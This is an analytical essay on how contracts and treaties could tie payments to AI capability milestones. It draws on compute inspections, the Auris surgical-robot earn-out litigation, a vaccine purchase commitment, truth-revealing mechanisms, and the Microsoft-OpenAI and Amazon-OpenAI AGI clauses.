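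Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use and tips from whistleblowers. Inspectors could demand access to a suspicious site, which arms-control specialists call a challenge inspection. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 NVIDIA H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

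An H100 performs roughly 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. A hidden cluster of 16 would need about four years to reach the upper limit of 10^24 operations, but could pass the lower limit in about two weeks. A data centre with 10,000 H100s would reach the upper limit in just over two days, probably before a challenge inspection could begin. The proposed treaty therefore gives inspectors continuous physical access to the monitored chips, at least until engineers develop tamper-resistant devices that can report how a chip is being used.

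Scher and colleagues consider this practical because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Inspectors would therefore probably find a large secret training run. But under a sharing treaty, the leader can train openly under inspection and then deny that the finished model has crossed the threshold.

The inspectors might know that a data centre performed 10^26 operations over eight months without knowing whether the run had failed, or whether better algorithms had made the model unusually capable. They might also be unable to classify some of the work. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to distinguish training from the use of existing models, but reinforcement learning mixes the two, because a model generates many answers and then learns from the best ones. A state that stole a rival's model could have a strong system without any training run.

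To establish a capability, someone has to test the finished model, and a dishonest state could submit a weaker one. Inspectors could guard against this by recording a digital fingerprint of the model at the end of the monitored training run and checking that the tested copy matches. They would also need enough time and computing power to get the model's best performance. Their tests might reveal military uses that the state wanted to keep secret. Finke warns that the tools for enforcing a limit on training may help little in checking whether a condition for relaxing it has been met. A capability threshold for payment would raise the same problem.

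Spies may detect some outcomes that the leader hides. An informant in the leader's laboratory might make the laggard certain that the model had crossed the threshold. But the laggard might prefer to lose the payment rather than risk exposing the informant by presenting the evidence. In that case, the outcome would be observable but not verifiable.

A treaty could instead let a state refuse the test and pay as if its model had passed. A leading state with military secrets might prefer this to letting foreign inspectors examine the model. A state that was behind would have to choose between revealing its weakness and paying for a capability it didn't have.

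## Who rules on whether a milestone was reached

After auditors test a model, someone has to decide whether the results show that it reached the milestone. The parties could leave this decision to one of themselves, an independent panel, an arbitrator or a court.

Letting one party decide is cheap but rarely sensible. A leader that would owe $30 billion once its model reached the milestone might never declare that it had, and a laggard with the same power would declare it too early. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026) recounts an earlier case of this kind. Under its contract, the drug company Glaxo owed royalties until the last valid claim in certain patents expired, not counting claims that had been "disclaimed". Glaxo disclaimed a key patent to end the royalties. The court allowed it because the contract provided for disclaimers and the other side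 could have negotiated a limit on them.

Courts set some limits. In another Delaware case, an underwriter could cancel a sale if, in its "absolute judgment," market conditions made the sale inadvisable, but the court still required it to judge honestly. A leader that lied about its model might therefore lose in court, but the laggard would have to prove what the leader had believed. Microsoft and OpenAI moved away from this arrangement in 2025 by agreeing that an expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI.

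### The Auris robots

Company takeovers offer the most experience with milestone disputes. When a seller thinks its company is worth more than the buyer will pay, the two often agree to an earn-out, which makes part of the price depend on later results. According to SRS Acquiom's *M&A Earnout and Milestone Trends*, 24 percent of purchases of private companies outside the life sciences included an earn-out in 2025.

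SRS Acquiom, which represents sellers after takeovers, reports that the parties contest at least 28 percent of earn-outs. Buyers pay about 21 cents of each dollar at stake. In roughly a tenth of deals with an earn-out, the buyer paid something only after the two sides renegotiated to avoid a lawsuit. Sellers often accept ambitious milestones, so the low payout is weak evidence of cheating. But the number of disputes supports a Delaware judge's remark, quoted in Mondaq's *Earnout Burnout*, that an earn-out often turns a disagreement over price into "tomorrow's litigation over the outcome".

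In February 2019 Johnson & Johnson (J&J) agreed to buy Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, for $3.4 billion plus up to $2.35 billion in milestone payments. Auris had two robots, iPlatform for general surgery and Monarch for reaching the lungs through the airways. In the table, "cleared" means cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

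| Milestone | Deadline | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| iPlatform cleared for one upper and one lower abdominal procedure | End of 2021 | $400 million |
| iPlatform cleared for four broader groups of procedures | End of 2023 | $150 million each |
| Monarch cleared for urological procedures | End of 2020 | $100 million |
| Monarch cleared for destroying diseased soft tissue | End of 2022 | $100 million |
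| Either robot cleared for a type of surgery inside the digestive tract | End of 2023 | $150 million |
| Robot sales reach $575 million | End of 2022 | $500 million |
| Robot sales reach $1.65 billion | End of 2024 | $500 million |

After the sale, J&J would control whether the robots reached these milestones. Auris therefore made it promise "commercially reasonable efforts", which the contract defined as the efforts J&J usually made for its own priority devices. Both sides understood that the only existing product fitting this description was Velys, an orthopaedic robot. J&J also promised not to act in order to avoid a payment, and not to consider the cost of the payments when making decisions.

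Within days of completing the purchase, J&J tested iPlatform against Verb, a rival robot it had been developing. Over 25 days, surgeons performed seven demanding operations on both machines, and more than 80 Auris employees stopped their normal work to prepare. iPlatform won, but J&J then merged the two projects, despite expecting a one-year delay. When J&J's chief executive asked why the combined project looked less valuable than the two separately, the chief financial officer pointed out that the comparison improved once he considered what would happen to the milestone payments.

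The FDA then ruled that new robots like iPlatform could not use the 510(k) route for their first clearance and needed a De Novo review instead. J&J wrote the value of all the milestones down to zero, which added about $984 million to its profits for the quarter. It also cancelled most of the staff bonuses tied to the milestones. It shelved iPlatform by the end of 2021 and never paid any of the $2.35 billion.

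Anyone could check whether the FDA had cleared a robot. Nobody disputed that J&J had missed the milestones, but the court had to decide why. The sellers sued in October 2020. The two sides exchanged over 1.5 million documents, and 32 witnesses testified at the ten-day trial in January 2024. The judge found that J&J had broken its promise about effort, largely because it had treated Velys much better than the sellers' robot.

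Nobody could know whether iPlatform would have succeeded with proper support, so the judge used the odds that the parties themselves had estimated at the time of the deal. These were 75 percent for the first milestone and 80 percent for five later ones, worth $750 million in total:

75% × $400 million + 80% × $750 million = $900 million

She added $61 million because J&J had lied about one of Monarch's milestones. J&J's chief executive had said the payment was so certain that the company treated it as part of the upfront price, although the company already knew that a patient had died in a related study and that the FDA was investigating.

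In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court removed the $300 million in damages for the first milestone. The trial judge had treated De Novo approval as equivalent to 510(k) clearance, reasoning that the parties had not foreseen the change. The Supreme Court thought they could have foreseen it, because the FDA had warned Auris before the sale that 510(k) might be unavailable. The other damages stood. J&J still had to pursue the milestones for later procedures, because iPlatform could have used the 510(k) route for them once it had De Novo approval. Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented the sellers, puts the final judgment at about $811 million, which presumably includes interest.

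The $300 million reduction shows the risk of tying a payment to a named AI test. A 24-hour trigger based on METR's 2025 tasks would have had the same problem. A Delaware court would probably not have accepted METR's later tasks as a substitute, because anyone who followed AI in 2025 could have foreseen that the old ones would become too easy. *Delaware Supreme Court's Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract* (Holmes, Halper and colleagues, 2026) advises defining a milestone to include any alternative or successor to the named approval.

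Sharing contracts may also need a promise about effort, since a leading firm could avoid paying by holding its model back. A judge can assess effort more concretely if the contract compares the firm with its own past conduct, as the Auris contract did. If a company normally releases a model three months after training it, a nine-month delay needs an explanation. That explanation may be safety testing, so punishing every delay would push firms to release dangerous models. But if the contract excused any delay attributed to safety, firms could easily evade it.

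The damages were also too low to deter a buyer that expected to avoid paying them. If J&J had kept its promise on the five later milestones, it could have expected to pay 80 percent of $750 million, or $600 million. After losing in court, it owed the same $600 million for them, plus interest. If a buyer in this position thinks the sellers have only an even chance of winning in court, breaking the promise halves its expected bill to $300 million, before legal costs.

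### Musk v. OpenAI

No court has yet shown how it would handle a capability milestone. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI ended without a ruling on AGI. Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its non-profit mission after he had given it $38 million. In May 2026 a jury found that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing and did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its finding and dismissed the claims (OPB, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*).

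Even a ruling on the merits would not have had to address AGI. The remaining questions were whether OpenAI's founders had misused Musk's donations and broken their promises to him, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*.

A sharing contract should state that the time limit for bringing a claim starts when the laggard learns of the milestone, or reasonably could have. Suppose a leader's model secretly reaches the milestone in 2027 and the laggard finds out in 2031. A three-year limit that ran from the day the model reached it would already have expired.

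### A committee for vaccines

The vaccine industry has a more encouraging precedent. In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to subsidise vaccines for poor countries against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year. Under the terms described in *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020), a manufacturer that promised to supply a share of the 200 million doses needed each year would receive the same share of the fund. A promise of 30 million doses a year would earn 15 percent, or $225 million. In return, the manufacturer had to keep its price at or below $3.50 a dose for ten years.

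A vaccine first had to meet a written target. According to WHO's *Target Product Profile (TPP) for the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)*, it had to:

- cover the strains behind at least 60 percent of serious infections in the target region, including strains 1, 5 and 14;
- require no more than three doses in a baby's first year, with the first possible by six weeks of age;
- last at least 24 months at 2 to 8°C.

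The target also included requirements for safety, the immune response and packaging. *Target Product Profile (TPP) for the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)*, from Gavi, the alliance that ran the programme, says every criterion had to be "unequivocal and measurable by vaccine developers". Later changes could only make the target easier to meet, so a manufacturer that had built a factory would not face a stricter test.

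An Independent Assessment Committee decided whether each vaccine met the target. Its members were experts in fields including public health, the vaccine business and contract law. A separate panel chose them and reviewed their conflicts of interest. Gavi lists four rulings between 2010 and 2017, all unanimous and in the manufacturer's favour. The committee ruled on Pfizer's vaccine four days after the World Health Organization (WHO) approved its quality, and on a new version of GSK's vaccine after one day. By contrast, the Auris sellers waited more than five years for a final judgment.

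The committee could work so quickly because WHO had already done most of the scientific review. The target was also close to existing products. When experts wrote it, one pneumococcal vaccine was on the market and two that covered more strains were in late-stage trials. Kremer and colleagues point out that a product's characteristics are easier to predict when it is nearly ready. The manufacturers wanted to pass, so they supplied the evidence themselves, and the donors also wanted vaccines to qualify. The committee never had to reject an application or make an unwilling party pay.

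More than 150 million children received the vaccines in the first decade, which saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Kremer and colleagues caution that nobody knows what would have happened without the commitment, and a later evaluation for Gavi found no evidence that the commitment had sped up research on the vaccines in development. The evidence that a panel can apply a precise target quickly still holds, because these doubts are about whether the subsidy was worthwhile.

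Rivals could write an equally precise target for an AI ability that is almost within reach, such as keeping a company's accounts for a month, but not for AGI. For distant targets, Kremer and colleagues recommend adding a market test. Poor countries had to request the vaccine and pay part of its cost, which helps keep donors from buying a product that meets the specifications but nobody wants. An AI contract could likewise require both a passed test and, say, $5 billion in sales, but a leader that used its model only internally would then owe nothing.

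Kremer and colleagues also warn that companies with products close to market may lobby for specifications that suit them and exclude their rivals. Under a contract that makes the leader pay, each firm would push for a test on which its own model did badly. The rule that a target can only become easier protected vaccine makers, who wanted to meet the target, but it would make an AI leader pay sooner. The firms would do better to require both sides' consent for any change.

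### Dividing the work

An arbitrator is a private judge whom the parties choose and pay. Arbitration suits technical disputes because the parties can keep their evidence secret and pick someone who understands AI. It also helps rivals in different countries, since courts in most countries enforce foreign awards under the 1958 New York Convention. The main drawback is that courts rarely correct an arbitrator's mistakes. If an arbitrator had made the Auris award, J&J would probably have had to pay the extra $300 million. A loser may also still go to court, as Tatis did.

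The best arrangement is probably to divide the questions between a panel and an arbitrator. A panel like the vaccine committee could decide within days whether a model had passed a written test. An arbitrator could decide whether a firm had held its model back, what an ambiguous term meant, or whether someone had lied during the negotiations. Settling these disputes takes witnesses and internal documents, which were decisive in the Auris case. If a trustee already held the money and paid it out on the panel's ruling, the laggard could collect without suing, and a leader that lost would have to sue to get the money back.

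### When both firms know but neither can prove it

None of these bodies can help if the firms know that a model has reached the milestone but cannot prove it to an outsider. In 1988, the economists John Moore and Rafael Repullo proposed a way to make the parties themselves reveal the truth. *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) explains it with an example of a buyer and a seller. The numbers in that example also fit two firms that jointly own an AI model.

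Suppose the contract requires A to buy B's stake in the model at its true value. The stake is worth $14 billion to either firm if the model has reached the milestone and $10 billion if it hasn't. Both firms know which, but no court can tell. A would like to say that the model has fallen short and save $4 billion. The contract sets out these steps, with all amounts in billions of dollars:

1. A reports whether the model has reached the milestone. If A says yes, it pays B 14 for the stake and the process ends.
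2. If A says no, B can accept this and receive 10, or challenge it.
3. If B challenges, A pays a fine of 9 to a third party. A may then buy the stake for 6.
4. If A buys, the third party passes the fine on to B. If A refuses, B must also pay a fine of 9, the third party keeps both fines, and a coin toss decides which firm gets the stake.

The offer in the third step is the test. A has already paid its fine, so it only compares what it can get now.

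| A's choice | Milestone reached | Milestone not reached |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the stake for 6 | 14 − 6 = 8 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Refuse and toss the coin | 14 ÷ 2 = 7 | 10 ÷ 2 = 5 |

A buys only if the model has reached the milestone, so B can predict the result of a challenge. If A has lied, B receives A's fine of 9 and the price of 6, a total of 15, which is better than the 10 it would get by staying silent. If A has told the truth, a challenge gives B a 50% chance of a stake worth 10, or 5 on average, minus a fine of 9, which leaves −4. B therefore challenges only if A has lied. A can predict this, so it tells the truth, because lying would leave it with 14 − 9 − 6 = −1 and honesty leaves it with 14 − 14 = 0. If both firms reason this way, neither pays a fine.

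The test works only if the stake is worth more when the model is better. Cash alone would not work, because $6 billion is worth the same whatever the model can do. The firms would need to include something like shares in the leader or a licence to its model.

Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole used mechanisms of this kind in 1999 to challenge a large part of contract theory. Economists had often explained business decisions, such as a company buying its supplier, by assuming that some outcomes are observable but not verifiable, so no contract can depend on them. *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2014) summarises the challenge. A court cannot judge the outcome, but it can read what each party announced and enforce the payments that follow. If both parties know the truth, the right sequence of announcements and fines should lead them to reveal it. By this argument, firms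 A and B would need no benchmark or panel. Maskin later asked why, if so, real institutions don't work as well as these mechanisms should.

### Small doubts and angry buyers

One answer is that the parties are never perfectly certain. Aghion and colleagues let each party make rare mistakes about the value. Suppose A misjudges the model about once in 10,000 times and B about once in 100, both consider the two outcomes equally likely before looking, and B expects A to be honest. B's engineers conclude that the model has reached the milestone, but A reports that it hasn't. B knows that it makes far more mistakes than A. With the error rates in Aghion and colleagues' example, B should be 99.5 percent sure that the mistake is its own.

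B therefore doesn't challenge A. But then A can safely lie whenever its model has reached the milestone, so B should not have expected honesty. The mechanism fails however rare the mistakes are. The example fits AI well because a leader usually knows its own model better than its rival does.

Aghion and colleagues also prove that more elaborate sequences of moves cannot fully solve the problem. For the kinds of payment rules that contracts normally need, there is always some tiny doubt that can lead the parties to settle on a wrong outcome. *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016) replies that this proof allows for a very broad range of mistakes, whereas people typically know their own preferences better than anyone else. However, honesty still breaks down in the example, even though A knows better than B what the stake is worth to A.

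People also behave differently from the theory when they are certain of a good's value. Fehr and colleagues ran such a mechanism in a laboratory, where both sides knew the exact value. A buyer announced the value, and a seller could challenge the announcement. For example, if a good was worth 200 and the buyer said 100, a challenge would trigger a fine and an offer to sell at 105. A buyer who cared only about money would take the offer.

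Buyers rejected 80 percent of these offers. They typically understated the value a little, and sellers rarely challenged small lies because they correctly expected a rejection. After a rejection, both sides paid large fines and no sale took place. Fehr and colleagues attribute the rejections mainly to retaliation rather than random mistakes, which would also have led buyers to accept offers they should have refused. When participants could opt out of the mechanism, most did.

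Smaller fines didn't solve the problem. Buyers still rejected 65 percent of the offers that followed small lies, and only 34.5 percent of announcements were true. *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2017) also found many lies in a test of Moore and Repullo's mechanism, even when both sides knew the value perfectly. The final version of the first study, *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2021), reports that a new mechanism designed with retaliation in mind achieved high rates of truth-telling.

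A company's board may be less easily offended than a laboratory participant, but rivals also have a strategic reason to retaliate. If A lies and B challenges, refusing the offer costs A only 1, because A gets 7 instead of 8, but it costs B 17, because B gets −2 instead of 15. A would refuse if each dollar B lost were worth at least six cents to A, which is plausible for two firms competing for the same market. B would then be better off not challenging, so A could lie without being challenged.

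### Renegotiating around the fines

The firms could also agree to avoid the fines. The third party keeps 18 if A refuses the offer and nothing if A buys. After a refusal, the firms would therefore gain 18 between them if A changed its answer before the third party collected, and B would be willing to pay A to do so.

Suppose A has lied about a model that did reach the milestone, and the firms would split this gain equally. Each would end up with −2 + 9 = 7. A would get only −1 by buying straight away, so it would refuse the offer and bargain. B can foresee this, so it stays silent and gets 10 instead of challenging and getting 7. A then pays 10 for a stake worth 14, which the mechanism was supposed to prevent.

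The contract could make A's first answer final and let the third party collect immediately from money the firms deposited in advance. The third party would have to refuse any offer to share the money, and a court would have to enforce fines almost as large as the stake, which American courts might treat as unlawful penalties. Rivals would probably do better to choose a cruder milestone that a panel can check than one they can see but can't prove.

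## Milestone clauses in OpenAI's contracts

From 2019, a clause in Microsoft and OpenAI's multibillion-dollar partnership made Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depend on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, which nobody knew how to check. The companies rewrote the clause twice and dropped it in April 2026, without ever having had to apply it.

### A licence that stopped at AGI

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and received exclusive cloud computing rights and a commercial licence. OpenAI planned to license only "some of our pre-AGI technologies", as quoted in Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). The 36-page contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit. It defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to TechYes' *Microsoft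 and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

This definition leaves a lot of room for argument. Suppose AI outperformed people at 80 percent of office work but could do no physical work, and office work earned 60 percent of all wages. AI would then outperform people at 48 percent of all work, measured by wages. OpenAI could call this AGI by leaving out physical work, but Microsoft could object that AI still falls short of most work when physical work is included.

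According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, OpenAI's board alone could decide whether the company had reached AGI. If the board declared AGI, Microsoft would lose access to later models, so the clause's loose wording favored OpenAI. The clause also gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI too early, whereas a contract that makes the leader pay gives the leader a reason to hide that it has crossed the threshold.

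OpenAI could not use this power freely, because it needed Microsoft's money and computers. Microsoft could also veto major changes to the company. Such changes required approval from investors who had put in most of the money, and GeekWire found in court records that Microsoft had put in 85 percent.

### Capped profits and the $100 billion test

OpenAI restructured in 2019 so that its investors could earn profits up to a cap. Anything above the cap would go to the non-profit that controlled the company, much as under Bostrom's ceiling on shareholders' profits. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, pointed out in an email that the cap was larger than most public companies. She was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic", and expected Microsoft to profit mainly from selling cloud services.

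By January 2023 Microsoft had committed $13 billion and could receive up to $92 billion, about seven times as much. The cap would rise with inflation and by a further 20 percent a year from 2025 until Microsoft reached it, according to California Insider. After four increases it would be $191 billion, even without inflation. If the increase applied to the unpaid balance, OpenAI would have had to pay Microsoft over $18 billion a year just to keep that balance from growing.

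The companies reportedly used these caps to make the AGI clause more concrete. Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. OpenAI still made the decision, but the new test favoured Microsoft because OpenAI could no longer cut it off before the technology was capable of generating those profits. When the agreement was reported in December 2024, OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder.

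An auditor can add up the profits a company has earned, but judging its ability to earn future profits requires a forecast. A model that makes $10 billion a year can generate $100 billion if customers keep using it for ten years, but few models stay competitive for even one year. OpenAI might have replied that the same research would also produce later models. The parties could therefore still have disagreed about whether the test was met, even though it specified a dollar figure.

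Profit also measures AGI poorly. A company could earn $100 billion from advertising in a chatbot that could not do most jobs.

### An expert panel

By 2025 OpenAI wanted to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and it needed Microsoft's approval. Futurism reported that Altman believed OpenAI would soon be able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was sceptical. The Decoder reported that Microsoft was withholding its approval because it wanted the AGI clause removed. A funding round led by SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the conversion by the end of the year.

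The two companies reached a compromise in October 2025. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. The table compares the terms that OpenAI (2025) announced with those that replaced them six months later.

| What Microsoft had | Until when, under the October 2025 terms | Until when, under the April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology | AGI | Ended at once |
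| A share of OpenAI's revenue | The panel verifies AGI | 2030, or sooner if payments reach a cap |
| Access to confidential research methods | The panel verifies AGI, or 2030 if that comes first | Not in the announcement |
| A licence to models and products | 2032 | 2032 |

The October deal let a more neutral judge decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and it reduced the consequences of that decision. If OpenAI reached AGI, Microsoft would still keep its licence until 2032, but it would lose its exclusive rights and its share of revenue, which was 20 percent according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*.

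The definition was no clearer, though. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out that the companies did not say who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use. This vagueness now helped Microsoft, which had no reason to want a ruling. OpenAI had to persuade the panel before it could stop paying, and experts without a test might well have decided that the evidence was insufficient.

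Neither chief executive thought much of the term "AGI", on which these clauses depended. Altman had called it "not a super useful term" in August, according to The Decoder. The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* reports that Nadella preferred to judge success by whether the world economy grew at 10 percent a year. With that measure, the parties would have argued about how much of the growth was due to AI rather than about what AI can do.

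One part of the deal did use a measurable quantity, computing power. Microsoft gained the right to pursue AGI by itself, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, its models would be subject to computing limits. These limits were set well above the size of the largest systems at the time.

### From a cap to a warrant

The October deal also removed the caps on Microsoft's returns and gave it an ordinary stake of about 27 percent, worth $135 billion. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim to everything above the caps. According to OpenAI's announcement, the foundation received about 26 percent of the company and a warrant, a right to additional shares that pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI described the additional stake as significant but did not disclose its size.

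Whether this was a good exchange for the Foundation depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps totaled $1 trillion. If the company were worth $500 billion, its value at the time of the deal, investors would have taken everything and the Foundation would have received nothing, whereas a 26 percent stake gives it $130 billion. If the company were worth $6 trillion, the caps would have left the Foundation $5 trillion, while the stake gives it $1.56 trillion plus whatever the warrant adds.

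The Foundation therefore exchanged a contract that paid only after enormous success for something close to a flat share. The warrant restores part of the old arrangement at very high valuations. It pays nothing if OpenAI is worth eight times as much in 2040, however much power the company has by then. Its condition is easy to verify, at least once OpenAI's shares trade on a stock exchange, because anyone can look up their price. But if AI transforms the economy by 2030, the Foundation will have to wait another decade for the additional shares.

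### Payments that no longer depend on AGI

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced a $110 billion funding round, including $50 billion from Amazon, Microsoft's main competitor in cloud computing. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI still owed Microsoft the revenue share, including on sales through other cloud providers, and the panel still had to verify any declaration of AGI.

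Two months later, the companies amended the agreement again. Microsoft announced that OpenAI would keep paying the same percentage through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. Neither company could then gain from a vague definition of AGI, because there was no milestone left to judge.

The year and the cap in the new payment rule are both simple to check. The cap is $38 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026). The Information reported that OpenAI might otherwise have paid as much as $135 billion through 2030, so the amendment could save it $97 billion.

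At 20 percent of revenue, payments reach $135 billion when revenue reaches $675 billion. Suppose OpenAI earns this over the five years from 2026, with annual revenue of $40, $75, $120, $180 and $260 billion. The table shows the total it would owe Microsoft by the end of 2030, in billions of dollars.

| When the panel would have verified AGI | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 8 | 38 |
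| End of 2027 | 23 | 38 |
| End of 2028 | 47 | 38 |
| End of 2029 | 83 | 38 |
| Not by the end of 2030 | 135 | 38 |

The amendment replaced a payment that depended heavily on a panel's view of AGI with a nearly fixed sum. OpenAI would owe less than $38 billion only if its revenue totaled less than $190 billion. On these figures, Microsoft does better under the new terms if the panel would have verified AGI before about August 2028, and OpenAI does better if the panel would have taken longer.

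### Why the companies dropped the clause

The companies may have removed the clause because they thought AGI was near, since a vague clause matters more when someone may soon invoke it. Altman's comments are some evidence for this. After the Amazon deal, he called AGI a "near-term thing", The Daily Star reports, and he told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached".

But judged by what each reportedly believed in 2025, Altman and Nadella would both have done better to keep the old clause. If Altman expected a panel to verify AGI by the end of 2026, he agreed to pay $38 billion instead of $8 billion. If Nadella still thought AGI was far off, he gave up most of $135 billion. Altman may have doubted that a panel would agree with him, and both may have been willing to pay for certainty. Even so, for the cap alone to look fair, Microsoft would have needed to see a 76 percent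 chance of verification by the end of 2026, assuming the only alternative was no verification before 2031.

The amendment also gave OpenAI the right to sell all its products through any cloud provider. In February, OpenAI had agreed to expand its contract with Amazon's cloud business by $100 billion over eight years, while Microsoft still had exclusive rights to host much of OpenAI's service for software developers. Microsoft had hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). The amendment settled the matter, and in return Microsoft no longer had to pay OpenAI a share of its own revenue and kept its licence and its stake.

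Cloud services were also worth more than the revenue share. In October 2025 OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion worth of these services from Microsoft, over six times the new cap. That figure is sales rather than profit, but it supports Hood's 2019 prediction about where the money would come from.

OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and said in June that it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing, as Wehner (2026) reports in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. A company that might owe $8 billion or $135 billion, depending on the opinion of an unnamed panel, is hard to value. Reuters notes that a cap on payments could help OpenAI make a stronger case to investors.

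According to The Decoder, the companies had been considering removing the clause since at least December 2024. That was long before the listing or the Amazon deal, so the clause itself was probably a nuisance to both. Progress in AI may have made its removal more urgent, but the cloud dispute and the planned listing better explain why the companies acted in April 2026.

### Brockman and the AGI era

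OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI president Greg Brockman told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". He left others to decide whether Astra met their own definition of AGI.

Siegler recounts in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration. Brockman replied that the term AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract, and he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

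Five months earlier, under the October terms, a formal declaration would have been the first step towards ending the revenue share. With the revenue in the example above, verification by the end of 2026 would have saved OpenAI $127 billion by 2030, and Microsoft would have lost the same amount.

A panel would have heard good arguments from both sides. Astra could fill in a draft tax return and lay out a circuit board, and it helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. But the newer GPT-6.2 Astra still fell short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that OpenAI defines AGI as systems generally smarter than humans, which is a different test from outperforming humans at most economically valuable work.

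Brockman's remarks are therefore weak evidence of what a panel would have decided. They do suggest that it is much easier for a company to announce AGI when the announcement is good publicity and doesn't change what the company owes.

### Amazon's $35 billion

Amazon's deal with OpenAI also contained a milestone, but this one released money to the developer. Amazon invested $15 billion at the start and committed to a further $35 billion. According to GeekWire, which examined the filings, Amazon could choose to buy the remaining shares at any time. Two events would oblige it to:

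- a "Mandatory Funding Event", which would give Amazon five business days to buy all the remaining shares, and whose definition the public filing redacts;
- a stock market listing by OpenAI.

If neither had happened by 31 December 2028, any unused part of the commitment would expire. It would also expire if the companies ended a separate, unpublished collaboration agreement. Each could ask a court to order the other to perform its part, and damages could not exceed the unpaid amount.

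Amazon's quarterly report referred only to OpenAI "meeting specified milestones", as quoted in Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026). The Financial Times reported that the milestone was AGI. GeekWire took Altman's remark about deals that stop at AGI as a sign that the milestone was something else. His remark does not settle the question, because a contract that pays out when AGI is reached is different from one that ends at that point.

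Amazon had completed its $50 billion investment in OpenAI by 31 July 2026. It invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the last $21.3 billion after 30 June, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. OpenAI had not listed its shares, and Amazon gave no reason for paying.

The payment could mean that OpenAI had secretly reached the milestone, but the instalments make this less likely. The mandatory event required Amazon to buy the whole remainder within five business days. A purchase of $13.7 billion, with more later, looks voluntary, unless the two payments were made just before and just after 30 June. Even if the first payment was voluntary, the second could have been mandatory.

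OpenAI's confidential filing in June made it likely that Amazon's money would soon fall due, though the filing alone would not have forced Amazon to pay. Once OpenAI notified Amazon of such a filing, Amazon had four weeks, or until five business days after OpenAI published the documents, whichever was later. Amazon also had a reason to buy before a listing, because it would receive preferred shares instead of common ones. Preferred shares usually rank ahead of common ones if a company fails, though they often convert to common shares when the company lists.

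The right to pay early spared the companies from judging whether a milestone had been met. It could do the same in a sharing contract, but only if the leader wanted to pay. Amazon received shares in a company it wanted to own, whereas a leader that sends $30 billion to a laggard receives nothing new.

### A promise to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI before it did. OpenAI left the details to later agreements but suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

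Under this promise, the laggard would help the leader, rather than the leader paying the laggard. The aim was to prevent a race in which neither side had time for safety. The promise could have removed much of the pressure to deploy early if rivals had believed it, but it lacked most parts of a contract. It named no other party, specified no amount of help and provided no remedy if OpenAI kept competing.

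The suggested trigger is also a forecast, which is even harder to verify than a capability. If OpenAI gave a rival a 40 percent chance of success and the rival succeeded, the estimate might still have been reasonable. OpenAI would also decide whether the rival was safety-conscious, so it could always find a reason to keep competing.

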